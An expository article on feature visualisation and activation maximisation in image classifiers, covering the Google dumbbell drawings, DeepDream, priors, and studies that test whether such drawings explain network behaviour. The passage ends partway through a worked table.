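# Using trained models for purposes they were not built for, as a way of studying them

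## What it means to use a trained model for something else

A trained model is a computer program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. No programmer chose these weights. Engineers design the program's layout, then run a training procedure that goes through examples and adjusts the weights to make wrong outputs less wrong. In an essay for Outland, the Chicago artist Nick Briz compares this to a Plinko board, a game in which a disc drops through rows of pegs into one of several slots. On a new board, nobody can tell where a disc will land. Training moves the pegs until the right discs fall into the right slots. After training, the program no longer needs the examples, because whatever it keeps of them is in the weights. But anyone who opens the file of weights finds numbers that look as random as they did before training.

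People usually study a trained model by running it on the task it was trained for and counting the errors. Another way is unintended use, which means running the model on a task, on an input or in a direction that its training did not cover, and looking at what comes out. Artists call this misuse, without implying malice. People hope the odd results show what the model has learned, but a standing concern is that the results show something else, such as artifacts of the method or the observer's expectations.

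Most of these experiments start from an image classifier, a language model or an image generator. An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for every category on a fixed list. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained theirs on 1.2 million images with labels from a list of 1,000 classes, so it outputs only a thousand scores for any picture. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("pizza" might be one token and "ing" another), and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Chatbot software writes a paragraph by repeatedly running the model, picking a token and adding it to the text. An image generator takes in a written description and outputs a picture. One common design, the diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes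 it in steps until a picture remains. The usual advice for Stable Diffusion, an open-source generator, is to use fifteen or twenty steps.

### Three kinds of unintended use

Inversion means fixing a model's output and searching for an input that produces it. With an image classifier, a researcher might search for pixels that get a high score for "flamingo", instead of supplying a photograph to be scored. With a language model, the researcher fixes the answer and searches for a prompt that produces it. This is sometimes called "running the model backwards", which is a convenient but loose description, because the model still computes forwards at every step of the search.

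A researcher can also run a model in the normal direction but give it an input its builders never intended, such as a blank image, a string of gibberish or a request for pure noise. A model's natural inputs resemble its training data, such as photographs for an image classifier or ordinary prose for a language model. Training pushes the model's outputs towards the right answers on the training examples but leaves its outputs on very different inputs open, so those outputs depend on how the weights happen to extrapolate.

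In other experiments the input and the direction are both ordinary, but the researcher reads the result as an answer to a different question. Simonyan and colleagues did this with a classifier they had trained only on labels naming the object in each photograph, with no information about where the object was. For each pixel in a photograph, they calculated how much a small change would move the score for a given class, and they treated the pixels with the largest effect as the object's rough location. They then used a standard segmentation program to cut out the object and drew a box around it. In a 2013 localisation contest, this method had an error rate of 46.4% on a measure that allows five guesses per image. The winner, which was trained on locations, had 29.9%, and their own entry from the year before, also trained on locations, had 50.0%. The classifier evidently held a fair amount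 of information about location, although it had not been trained to locate objects. This result is unusually easy to check because the contest had correct answers to compare it with, whereas a picture of the ideal flamingo has none.

### The idea in glitch art

Researchers came to such experiments partly from debugging, and artists came from glitch art, the practice of breaking digital media and working with the results. Briz (2023), in *How to Glitch AI*, defines a glitch as an unexpected moment that makes people notice something about a system that they would have missed. His example is a picture of a flamingo that looks the same on the screen as a JPEG, a PNG or a GIF. Corrupting the three files distorts the picture in different ways, because each format stores it by different rules, and the damage makes those rules visible.

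Glitch artists have long used tools for purposes they were not made for, such as editing pictures in music software or sound in an image editor. In the chapter *misused models*, Briz applies this practice to AI and proposes making images with a model trained to produce something else. He took GoogLeNet, a classifier that Google researchers developed in 2014, and used another programmer's code notebook to search for the pixels that score highest as "flamingo". Google researchers had already done the same to understand the model's mistakes, and some of their images of dumbbells included human arms.

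Briz's flamingo is an abstract pattern that, he admits, may not look like a flamingo to the reader. He calls it the purest expression of a flamingo that the machine can imagine, but then says more cautiously that such artefacts "begin to hint at the patterns this model identified". The cautious claim is easier to defend because this kind of search settles on a local peak, an image that no small change would improve, and a quite different image may score higher.

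*Using Generative AI as an Artistic Material* (Broad, 2024) sorts what artists do to generative models by the part they change: the inputs, the weights, the training or the computation. Artists who change the inputs feed the network blank images or other data at or beyond the edge of what its builders had in mind. Mario Klingemann, in his note on Verse, describes mutating and blending the weights of networks he had already trained until they misread both textures and meanings. Broad changed the training by setting two generators to imitate each other without any data. Artists can also change the computation while the model is running. In Metacreation's *Model Bending (ComfyUI)*, the user picks a layer in the middle of an image generator and changes its activations, the numbers that a network's units output for a particular input, before they reach later layers.

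Of Broad's four approaches, only working on the inputs leaves the model unchanged. Someone who scrambles the weights is then studying a different model, and learns about the original much as a neurologist learns about the brain from an injury, where it is easier to tell that a part matters than what it does. Inversion, strange inputs and rereading the output all keep the weights fixed, which makes their results somewhat easier to trace to the original model.

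### Why inversion has no single answer

A classifier discards most of the information in its input. CaffeNet, a much-studied classifier, takes colour pictures of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers, and outputs 1,000 scores. A vast number of possible pictures must therefore share any given set of scores.

In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) took one photograph and recorded the 1,000 numbers that a classifier computes from it just before its final step. Starting from random noise, they then searched for images that would give nearly the same numbers, and printed five of these reconstructions side by side. They treated the differences among the reconstructions as the finding, because whatever varies has little effect on those numbers. Printing only one reconstruction would hide this variation and suggest that the model had stored one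 particular image.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, under mild assumptions, different prompts almost surely produce different internal states in a standard language model. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from those states. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the recorded state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. But the algorithm needs the internal state at every position, and the model's answer alone provides far less information, since a great many prompts can produce the answer "yes". *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) also warns that when a search generates an input to approximate a language model's output, there is in general no guarantee that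 this input resembles the original.

### How the search works

For images the standard search procedure is activation maximisation. The researcher picks one activation, or one of the output scores, and changes the image step by step so that the number rises. When the aim is to show what a unit responds to, people call the resulting picture a feature visualisation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write one step as

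$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ is the activation or score, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the step size. The gradient $\partial a/\partial x$ gives, for every pixel, how fast the score would rise if that pixel became a little brighter. The last term represents the prior, a constraint the researcher adds to make the results look like natural images. $R$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural by the researcher's chosen standard, and $\varepsilon_2$ sets how much the penalty counts. Training uses much the same calculus, but changes the weights while the images stay fixed.

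Suppose an image has only three pixels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the model's score for some class is $2a - b$. The gradient is then (2, −1, 0) everywhere. The search starts from uniform grey, with a step size of 0.25 and no prior. Each step adds 0.5 to $a$, subtracts 0.25 from $b$ and leaves $c$ unchanged, and a pixel that would go past 0 or 1 stops at that limit.

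| Step | a | b | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

After that the pixel values stop changing, and the score is 2, the highest possible. A researcher can learn something about the model from the bright first pixel and the dark second one, but not from the grey third pixel, which kept its starting value because the score doesn't depend on it. If the search had started with $c$ at 0.9, it would have ended at (1, 0, 0.9) with the same score. But a viewer who has the picture and not the formula could easily conclude that the class involves a patch of grey.

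We now add a prior $R$, equal to half the sum of the squared pixel values, and set $\varepsilon_2$ to 0.25 as well. This prior mildly favors dark images, and the penalty in Simonyan and colleagues' formula has the same form. The first pixel still ends at 1 and the second at 0. The third loses a quarter of its value at every step and fades to black, whatever its starting value. A researcher who repeats the search to check the result will therefore find the black pixel every time, even though it comes from the penalty and still has nothing to do with the model.

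In a real network the gradient changes from image to image, and nobody can read the score off a formula. Without a prior, the search tends to end in noise. Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image, raised CaffeNet's "bell pepper" score, and got a picture that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would recognise as one. This is an adversarial pattern, an input that scores highly for a class although people see noise or something else in it. Simple priors that smooth the image or penalise extreme pixels help a good deal, but they tend to produce several pieces of pepper scattered about the frame. Nguyen and colleagues raise the possibility that the network learned only the shiny green skin and not the whole vegetable. They also suggest that, in a search that works pixel by pixel, adding another bit of skin may be easier than arranging one pepper properly. We cannot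 tell from the picture alone which explanation is right.

Stronger priors make the pictures much more lifelike. Researchers can train a second network to generate realistic images and then search only among the images it can produce. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) found that this gives the most photographic results, but that it may no longer be clear what came from the model and what came from the prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi argued for using a prior because a classifier drops fine detail it does not need for its labels, and the prior restores some of that detail, which people need to make sense of a picture. This is reasonable as long as nobody attributes the restored detail to the classifier.

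Repeating the search from different random starts can also miss some of what a unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues report that different starts often lead to similar images, even when the unit responds to more than one kind of thing. One unit in CaffeNet responded to both human faces and lion faces, and searches that produced only human faces would not have revealed its response to lions.

### Exploring and confirming

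How far a researcher can rely on such a picture depends on whether it is used to suggest a hypothesis (exploratory use) or to establish one (confirmatory use). Crook (2021), in *Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization*, a post for the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems, points out that the tweaking happens at two levels. The search adjusts the pixels, and the researchers adjust the search. They don't fix the procedure in advance, but keep the changes that make the pictures easier for people to read. He argues that researchers therefore shouldn't infer from readable pictures that the network itself is readable. He would still keep the method, because researchers have to explore before they have a clear hypothesis to test.

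Repeating an exploration does not turn it into a test. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) argues that, in statistics generally, exploring and confirming need different study designs, and that adding a significance test at the end does not make a study confirmatory. It also helps to have a claim that could turn out wrong, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) asks researchers to state their hypotheses in measurable terms. For example, the claim that painting out the legs in photographs of flamingos will lower the model's score can be checked in an afternoon, while the claim that a picture shows the model's idea of a flamingo is hard to refute.

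A confirmatory study also needs a control, a comparison run that shows how much of a result comes from the method rather than from what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, a language model, with its weights randomised. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could still sort positive from negative reviews to some extent, even though this BERT had learned nothing. For confirmatory but not exploratory work, the paper recommends repeating the analysis on randomised copies of the network to see whether the trained one stands out. Twenty copies are enough to reach the customary 5% threshold.

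Suppose a search for "flamingo" produces a pink curve on a blue ground. The model may have learned that flamingos have long bent necks. The training photographs may mostly have had water in them, in which case any classifier trained on them would have picked up the blue. The prior may have favoured smooth curves. The blue may be left over from the image the search began with. A viewer who knows the label may also be seeing a neck in a squiggle (Briz counts the viewer's bias among the things a glitch can expose). In any such case, the question is whether what people see came from the model, its training data, the prior, the search or the viewer.

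## An image classifier used to draw: the dumbbell with an arm

In June 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google published *Inceptionism*, a post with pictures they had made using image classifiers. They wanted to check what a network had learned about each class. The four pictures for the class "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The post attracted so much interest that they released their code two weeks later, and other writers soon cited the dumbbells as evidence of how such networks go wrong.

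### Earlier searches

The method was much older than the post. *Creation By Refinement* (Lewis, 1988) described training a network to recognise patterns of some class, then starting from a haphazard "creation" and refining it by gradient descent, the same kind of search used in training. Lewis wanted to generate new patterns, not explain the network. In *Shape and Texture Generation by Neural Network Creation Paradigm*, Lewis (1991) applied the idea to computer graphics and admitted that nobody could predict how large a network a problem would need or how long it would take to train.

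Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and used it to study what units two or three layers into a network respond to. They searched for an image that strongly activated a unit, rather than collecting the training images that activated it most, because a researcher who collects images has to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common. Their networks were small and had been trained without labels on either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of photographs of 12 by 12 pixels. The search started from random pixels and adjusted them to increase the unit's activation until it hardly rose any more. After each step, the image was rescaled to the average strength of the training examples, because otherwise the search could have raised the activation simply by making the pixel values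 larger.

They ran the search from nine random starts for each unit, and to their surprise most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also showed each unit's pattern to the other units, and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for. But with larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starts no longer led to the same pattern. They suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple. Even a 20-by-20 patch has less than a hundredth of the pixels in a CaffeNet input image.

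Simonyan and colleagues believed they were the first to apply the method to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels made one thing easier, since they knew which output stood for which class. They also had to choose between raising the class's score and raising its probability. A classifier turns its scores $S$ into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

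$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Suppose there are only two classes, dumbbell and barbell, and both score 2, so each has a probability of 50%. If the search lowers the barbell score to 0, the probability of a dumbbell rises to 88%, although the picture has become no more like a dumbbell. Simonyan and colleagues therefore raised the score rather than the probability, which made their pictures clearer. *Feature Visualization* reports the same result but suggests another possible reason, that searching through the softmax formula is harder.

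### From noise to a banana

One of the Google pictures is a banana. To draw one, a researcher starts with an image of random noise and runs activation maximisation on the classifier's "banana" score. Each step changes the pixels slightly to raise the score, and the classifier then scores the new image. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps for its own pictures.

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Going Deeper With Convolutions*, designed GoogLeNet as a stack of 22 layers for classifying images and detecting objects, and its only input is a picture. When researchers use it to draw, the network still runs forwards at every step, as a diagram in *Sensory Optimization* (2019) shows. People often describe this as running the network in reverse. In his essay for Outland, Briz writes that the Google researchers used the network the "wrong way", putting in predictions and getting back an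 image, and Mordvintsev and colleagues themselves write of turning the network upside down. If the network did turn a prediction into a picture, the picture would be the network's output alone, but a picture found by a search also depends on where the search began, how long it ran and what rules the researcher set.

Without such rules the search tends to produce noise, as it did with CaffeNet's bell pepper, because small gains from thousands of scattered pixels add up to a high score. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of the noise to the network's design. Some layers skip positions as they move across the image or merge several positions into one, and this seems to leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the search copies into the picture.

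Mordvintsev and colleagues added a prior that the image should have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. A common form of this prior, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and penalises larger sums. In a row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, the differences add up to 3. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 has just as many bright pixels, but only a single edge, so its differences add up to 1. The search will therefore choose the second row unless the first raises the score by enough to outweigh the extra penalty. This removes a good deal of noise, but it also discourages real edges, such as those of a banana.

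Researchers have tried many other priors. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new ones because earlier pictures were hard to recognise. One can blur the image a little at every step. One can also shift, rotate and rescale it at random before each step, so that a pattern that works only in one exact position gains little. *Feature Visualization* shifted its images by up to 16 pixels and rotated them by up to 5 degrees. The strongest priors are generators trained on photographs, which *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used to produce pictures that look almost real.

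None of these corrects every fault. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, explain why drawings of ostriches tend to have several heads. A step that raises the ostrich score both strengthens the ostrich already in the picture and starts new ones elsewhere, and the gradient doesn't separate the two. They got fewer extra heads by starting with a blurry object and then changing the middle of the picture more often than the edges, so the single ostrich in the middle is partly a result of their method.

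### Amplifying what a layer detects

Many of the strangest pictures in the Google post, such as the fish with a dog's head, came from a procedure in which nobody chose a class. The user supplies a photograph, picks a layer of the network, and changes the photograph so that the layer responds more strongly to whatever it already responds to. The procedure became known as DeepDream, after the *DeepDream* code that Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released on 1 July 2015. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) calls such exaggeration "caricaturization" and treats it separately from activation maximisation for a single chosen unit.

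Each step changes the image to increase the sum of the layer's squared activations, and the squaring helps explain the results. The gradient of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the gradient of $a$, so a unit with an activation of 3 contributes three times as much to the change in the pixels as a unit with an activation of 1, if the two are otherwise alike. Suppose a cloud slightly activates some units that respond to birds. The first step makes the cloud a little more like a bird, which raises those activations, so the next step pushes harder in the same direction. After enough steps, a detailed bird appears in the sky.

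What appears depends on the layer, the network and the photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues got strokes and simple ornaments from the lower layers and whole objects from the higher ones. One of their networks, trained mostly on pictures of animals, produced animals. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, while birds and insects appeared among leaves. They also fed each result back into the network, zooming slightly every time. Somebody still has to choose the layer, the zoom and the number of repetitions, all of which the user sets in the released code, so the researchers go too far when they write that the result comes purely from the network if this process starts from noise.

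A dog in a cloud is thus evidence that some units in the layer respond to dog-like shapes and that something in the cloud activated them. It does not show which features the classifier uses to label a photograph as a dog. A drawing of a chosen class is more relevant to that question because it is made by raising the class's score, which the classifier uses to choose a label.

### From the arms to the training photographs

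A good classifier should learn that a fork has a handle and two to four tines, and that its colour doesn't matter. If a classifier's drawings of dumbbells include arms, then arms presumably raise its dumbbell score, probably because the training photographs showed people lifting the weights. A network trained on such photographs might miss a dumbbell on the floor, or mistake an arm alone for one.

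Mordvintsev and colleagues tentatively attributed the arm to the training photographs and added that such pictures could help to correct faults in training. Birkett (2015), in *What the dog-fish and camel-bird can tell us*, drew a stronger conclusion from the drawings, that the network can't distinguish what is usual from what is necessary. She took them to show a dumbbell "requiring an arm", which she compared to believing that cherries occur only on top of ice cream sundaes. Briz, in Outland, writes that GoogLeNet may label a coffee mug as a dumbbell, especially if a muscular arm is holding it.

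There is a fair case for using the drawing to infer what the classifier's score depends on. If arms and weights appear together in most photographs, the highest-scoring photographs won't show which one affects the score. *Feature Visualization* argues that a search can separate the two, because nothing in the search favours adding things that merely tend to accompany the cause. A rule about neighbouring pixels also contains no information about arms, but a generator trained on photographs of weightlifters does, and could have supplied the arm by itself. This is why the paper warns that strong priors bring misleading correlations back. Mordvintsev and colleagues don't say exactly which prior they used for the dumbbells. *Feature Visualization* reports that their 2015 work used random shifts and several image scales, and also tried Gaussian mixtures, a simple statistical model, as a prior for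 classes.

But a feature can raise the score without being required. Imagine three classifiers whose dumbbell score depends only on whether a picture contains a dumbbell and whether it contains an arm. Classifier A gives 10 points for the dumbbell and 2 for the arm. B gives 6 points for each. C gives 12 points if both are present and none otherwise.

| Photograph | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell with an arm | 12 | 12 | 12 |
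| Dumbbell alone | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Arm without a dumbbell | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest-scoring picture for all three is a dumbbell with an arm, so we can't tell them apart from the drawing. But they would behave very differently on photographs. A would recognise a dumbbell on the floor almost as well as one in a hand. Birkett's reading is right only if the classifier is something like C. The mistake Briz describes with the mug requires something like B, and the arm would have to count for more towards "dumbbell" than the mug does towards "coffee mug". C would never make that mistake, because it gives no points without a dumbbell.

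### Checking on photographs

One could test whether the classifier treats an arm as evidence of a dumbbell by comparing its dumbbell scores on photographs of dumbbells with arms, dumbbells without arms, and arms holding other things. Mordvintsev and colleagues report no such test in their post, and they don't say how many of the training photographs had arms in them. A person could count those, since ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs for a typical class. The count wouldn't replace the test, because a network trained only on dumbbells in hands might still have learned to ignore the hands.

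*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes a method suited to testing this kind of hypothesis. The researcher collects photographs that show a concept, here arms, along with a set of random photographs, and records the activations both sets produce in one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's dividing surface, pointing towards the arm activations, is called a concept activation vector. The researcher can then measure whether moving the activations in that direction raises the dumbbell score. The result depends on the choice of photographs, so if all the arms are in gyms, the direction will partly represent gyms.

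*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected real photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Each photograph shows something that often accompanies the object, but not the object itself, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. It kept only the photographs that four different classifiers all labeled as the missing object. Using real photographs has an advantage over painting the arm out of an existing picture, because the painted patch may itself change the score. Because the photographs were chosen for causing the mistake, they show that it happens but not how often.

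Dumbbells are one of those 100 classes, so there are pictures without a dumbbell that all four classifiers label as a dumbbell. This supports the general worry about the class, though the misleading object need not be an arm. *SpurLens* (2025) used the same 100 classes to test five multimodal models, which take in both pictures and text. It used GPT-4 to propose 32 possible cues for each class, then measured how much each cue changed the models' success at recognising the object. For dumbbells, the most influential cue was a kettlebell for one model, a yoga block for two, floor tiles for another and a fitness tracker for the last. These cues changed the success rate by 6 to 12.7 percentage points. None of them was an arm, although the fitness tracker had the largest effect and people usually wear one on the wrist. These models are very unlike Google's classifier of 2015, so the results can't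 establish what it had learned. They show that a cue can make recognition easier without being necessary, as in classifier A.

### The purest flamingo

Briz made his flamingo with a notebook by Tim Sainburg, who had recreated the Google experiment. Briz's claim in Outland about the "purest expression" of a flamingo would be literally true only if there were one best image and the search found it.

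If the "purest" flamingo is the image that the classifier scores highest as a flamingo, any prior makes it harder to find. When a smoothness penalty changes the result, the image is normally smoother but scores lower. Without the penalty, the search could reach a higher-scoring image, but it would probably look like static and be unrecognisable as a flamingo.

Even the way a program measures its steps can change the picture. For most of its images, *Feature Visualization* described the picture as a sum of coarse and fine waves instead of a grid of pixels, and scaled the waves so that the fine ones had no advantage. In theory this leaves the score and its peaks unchanged, but it changes which peak the search climbs, and the resulting pictures were quite different. The paper calls them much better, but says a fair comparison is hard to make.

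The results also depend heavily on the starting image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, shows this with four runs of the same search side by side. Nguyen and colleagues used this dependence in their 2016 paper. They grouped all the training photographs of a class into ten clusters according to the activations they produced near the end of the network. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started a search from this blurred average instead of from noise. For the class "bell pepper", the searches produced a single red pepper on white, several red ones together, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. Some of what appears in these pictures may have been in the averages from the beginning, but they all came from the same output of the same network.

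Their drawings of fishing reels are directly relevant to the dumbbells. Some show a reel by itself on a plain background, and others show people fishing at sea. A researcher who had only the drawings with people might wrongly conclude that the training images never showed a reel without an angler. The network may also assign a drawing to a class other than the one it was drawn for. It labelled two of the "grocery store" drawings most confidently as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" in second place.

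*Feature Visualization* instead gets several pictures by searching for a whole set of images at once, with a term that penalises them for resembling one another. Resemblance is measured by comparing which of the network's features tend to be active together in each image. This corrected a mistaken reading of one unit in GoogLeNet. A single drawing for the unit had eyes and edges that curved downwards, which suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The set included drawings without eyes and one with edges that curved upwards, so fur seemed a better guess. The photographs that activated the unit most showed that this was broadly right. One was of a spoon with a colour and texture much like dog fur. Drawings for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars, which no single picture would have suggested. One risk of the method is that the penalty can itself add things to a picture,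 including eyes, to make it differ from the others.

Briz's picture is one of many images that GoogLeNet would score highly as a flamingo, and a different starting image or prior would have given him another. Google's researchers printed four dumbbell pictures rather than one. But if all four searches began from noise, they may have led to similar pictures, and a search that began from an average of photos of dumbbells on a rack might have produced one with no arm.

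## Testing whether the drawings explain the classifier

If a drawing explains what a unit responds to, people who have seen it should be better at predicting how the unit will respond to a photograph. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) points out that researchers spent years improving their drawings before anyone measured this. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues made the first measurements in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020).

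### Choosing between two photographs

They used GoogLeNet and made their drawings with the method from *Feature Visualization*. GoogLeNet computes each unit's activation at many positions across a picture, so they averaged these to get one activation per picture. They then ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by how strongly each activated a given unit.

On one side of the screen, a participant saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly, and on the other side, nine that activated it weakly. In the middle were two new photographs. One was among the 20 that activated the unit least, and the other ranked between 91st and 110th by how strongly it activated the unit. The participant had to pick the one that activated the unit more strongly and say how confident they were, and then learned whether they were right. The reference images were either drawings or photographs, and in a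 control condition there were none.

Ten people who already knew about such networks did this for 45 units. They were right 82% of the time with drawings and 92% with photographs. Without reference images they were right close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with drawings. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that the drawings did worse.

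The gap was wider in their second experiment, which had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and tested 80 units. With the same arrangement of reference images, participants scored 72% with drawings and 91% with photographs. With only one strongly activating reference image, they scored about 65% and 73%. Laypeople did about as well as experts. Critics had also suspected that published drawings come from unusually readable units, but in the first experiment participants did only slightly better on units picked for their readability than on random ones, and the difference was not significant.

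The test measures how well people can match reference images to photographs from the two ends of a unit's range, so it provides little evidence about the many photographs that activate the unit moderately. Borowski and colleagues designed the test to get the best performance they could, so 82% is a generous estimate of how much the drawings help. Photographs may also seem to have an unfair advantage as references, because the right answer is another photograph from the top of the same ranking. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that the drawings are supposed to explain what units do with natural images.

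But participants can match pictures without knowing what activates the unit. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and most photographs with grass also show cows. A participant who sees nine cows in fields will correctly pick the new photograph with a cow, but will wrongly believe that the unit detects cows. *Feature Visualization* claimed that drawings separate what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. Testing that claim requires pictures of cows without grass or grass without cows.

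### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by hiding part of the picture. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. They put the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants looked at nine reference images and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. For example, someone who knew that a unit responds to grass would choose the copy with the grass showing, even if the square hid a cow.

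They ran the test online with 50 people for each kind of reference image. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they assumed that the main object matters. Those who saw drawings were right about 67% of the time, but so were those who saw ordinary photographs, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or a mixture of photographs and drawings.

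This is evidence against the claim that drawings are especially good at isolating causes, though the test may not be sensitive enough to settle it. Even the blurred photographs, which make the important patch almost obvious, raised the score by only a few points. So the task may be difficult for other reasons, which could make a real difference between drawings and photographs hard to detect.

The task can also be too easy. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used the task with 191 participants to test MACO, a newer drawing method, on units that each stood for a whole class. In a pilot study with 42 people, even the control group was right 83% of the time with one way of placing the squares. People can often guess which part of a photograph matters for a familiar object, so a high score means little without a control group.

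### Comparing activations inside the network

A drawing might be accurate but hard for people to read, so Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, devised a check that needs no human judges. As a photograph of a cat passes through the classifier's many layers towards a high "cat" score, it activates some units strongly and others weakly. If a drawing of "cat" shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate mostly the same units.

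They tested this on GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1. They chose ten classes at random and made ten drawings for each. Then they recorded the activations that the drawings and photographs produced in every layer, leaving out photographs that the network misclassified. To compare two images in a layer, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. If three units have activations of 9, 4 and 1 for one image and 100, 50 and 2 for another, the correlation is 1, because the order is the same. Unrelated orders give a correlation of about 0.

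A raw correlation is hard to interpret, since any two photographs will have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore placed it on a scale between two baselines:

$$\text{scaled similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{drawing}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{different}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{drawing}}$ is the average between photographs and drawings of the same class. If these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.32 in some layer, the scaled similarity is $(0.32 - 0.3) / (0.5 - 0.3) = 0.1$. A score of 1 would mean that drawings of cats resemble photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 would mean that the drawings resemble photographs of cats no more than photographs of pizzas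 do.

The scaled similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Some rise is expected there, because the search made each drawing by raising the score that the last layer computes. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The researchers computed only a sample of the possible comparisons, because they estimated that the full set would take about 1,800 years.

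Differences in the earliest layers may not matter much, because units there respond to edges and colours, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful drawing may have unusual edges and colours. But the mismatch continues into later layers, which is more worrying because units there respond to parts of objects, according to *Feature Visualization*. If a drawing shows what the network detects as a cat's ear, it should produce activations in those layers similar to those from a real ear.

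An anonymous reviewer asked whether the drawings failed only because they look unlike anything in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs, one containing only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled one another much more than the drawings resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that an ordinary change in the kind of image was not enough to explain the failure. But this control compares unfamiliar photographs with one another, while the original check compares drawings with photographs. Comparing photographs of cats with paintings of cats would be closer to the original check.

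Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images. This is a broad conclusion from ten classes in one network, and they say that other networks might give different results. Still, their findings weaken the inference from the dumbbell drawings. The drawn arm may well have helped raise the dumbbell score, but if the drawing got its score through activations that photographs seldom produce, an arm in a photograph might raise the score much less.

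A method could also pass the check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass but whose drawings show realistic cows on grass. These drawings would pass, although the unit does not respond to the cows. Strongly activating photographs would pass too, simply because they are photographs.

### What the highest and lowest points leave open

The check applies to the drawings that researchers make, but Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about ideal ones. It assumes that the search finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, and that the user knows both values. The theorem concerns how well the user can then predict the activation for any other image.

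Take an image with a single pixel $x$, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two units with the activations $f$ and $g$:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 0.01x & \text{if } 0 \le x \le 0.9 \\ 0.009 + 9.91\,(x - 0.9) & \text{if } 0.9 < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

The first unit responds in proportion to the pixel's brightness. The second hardly responds until the pixel is nearly white, and then its activation rises steeply and linearly to 1.

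| Pixel value | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5045 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

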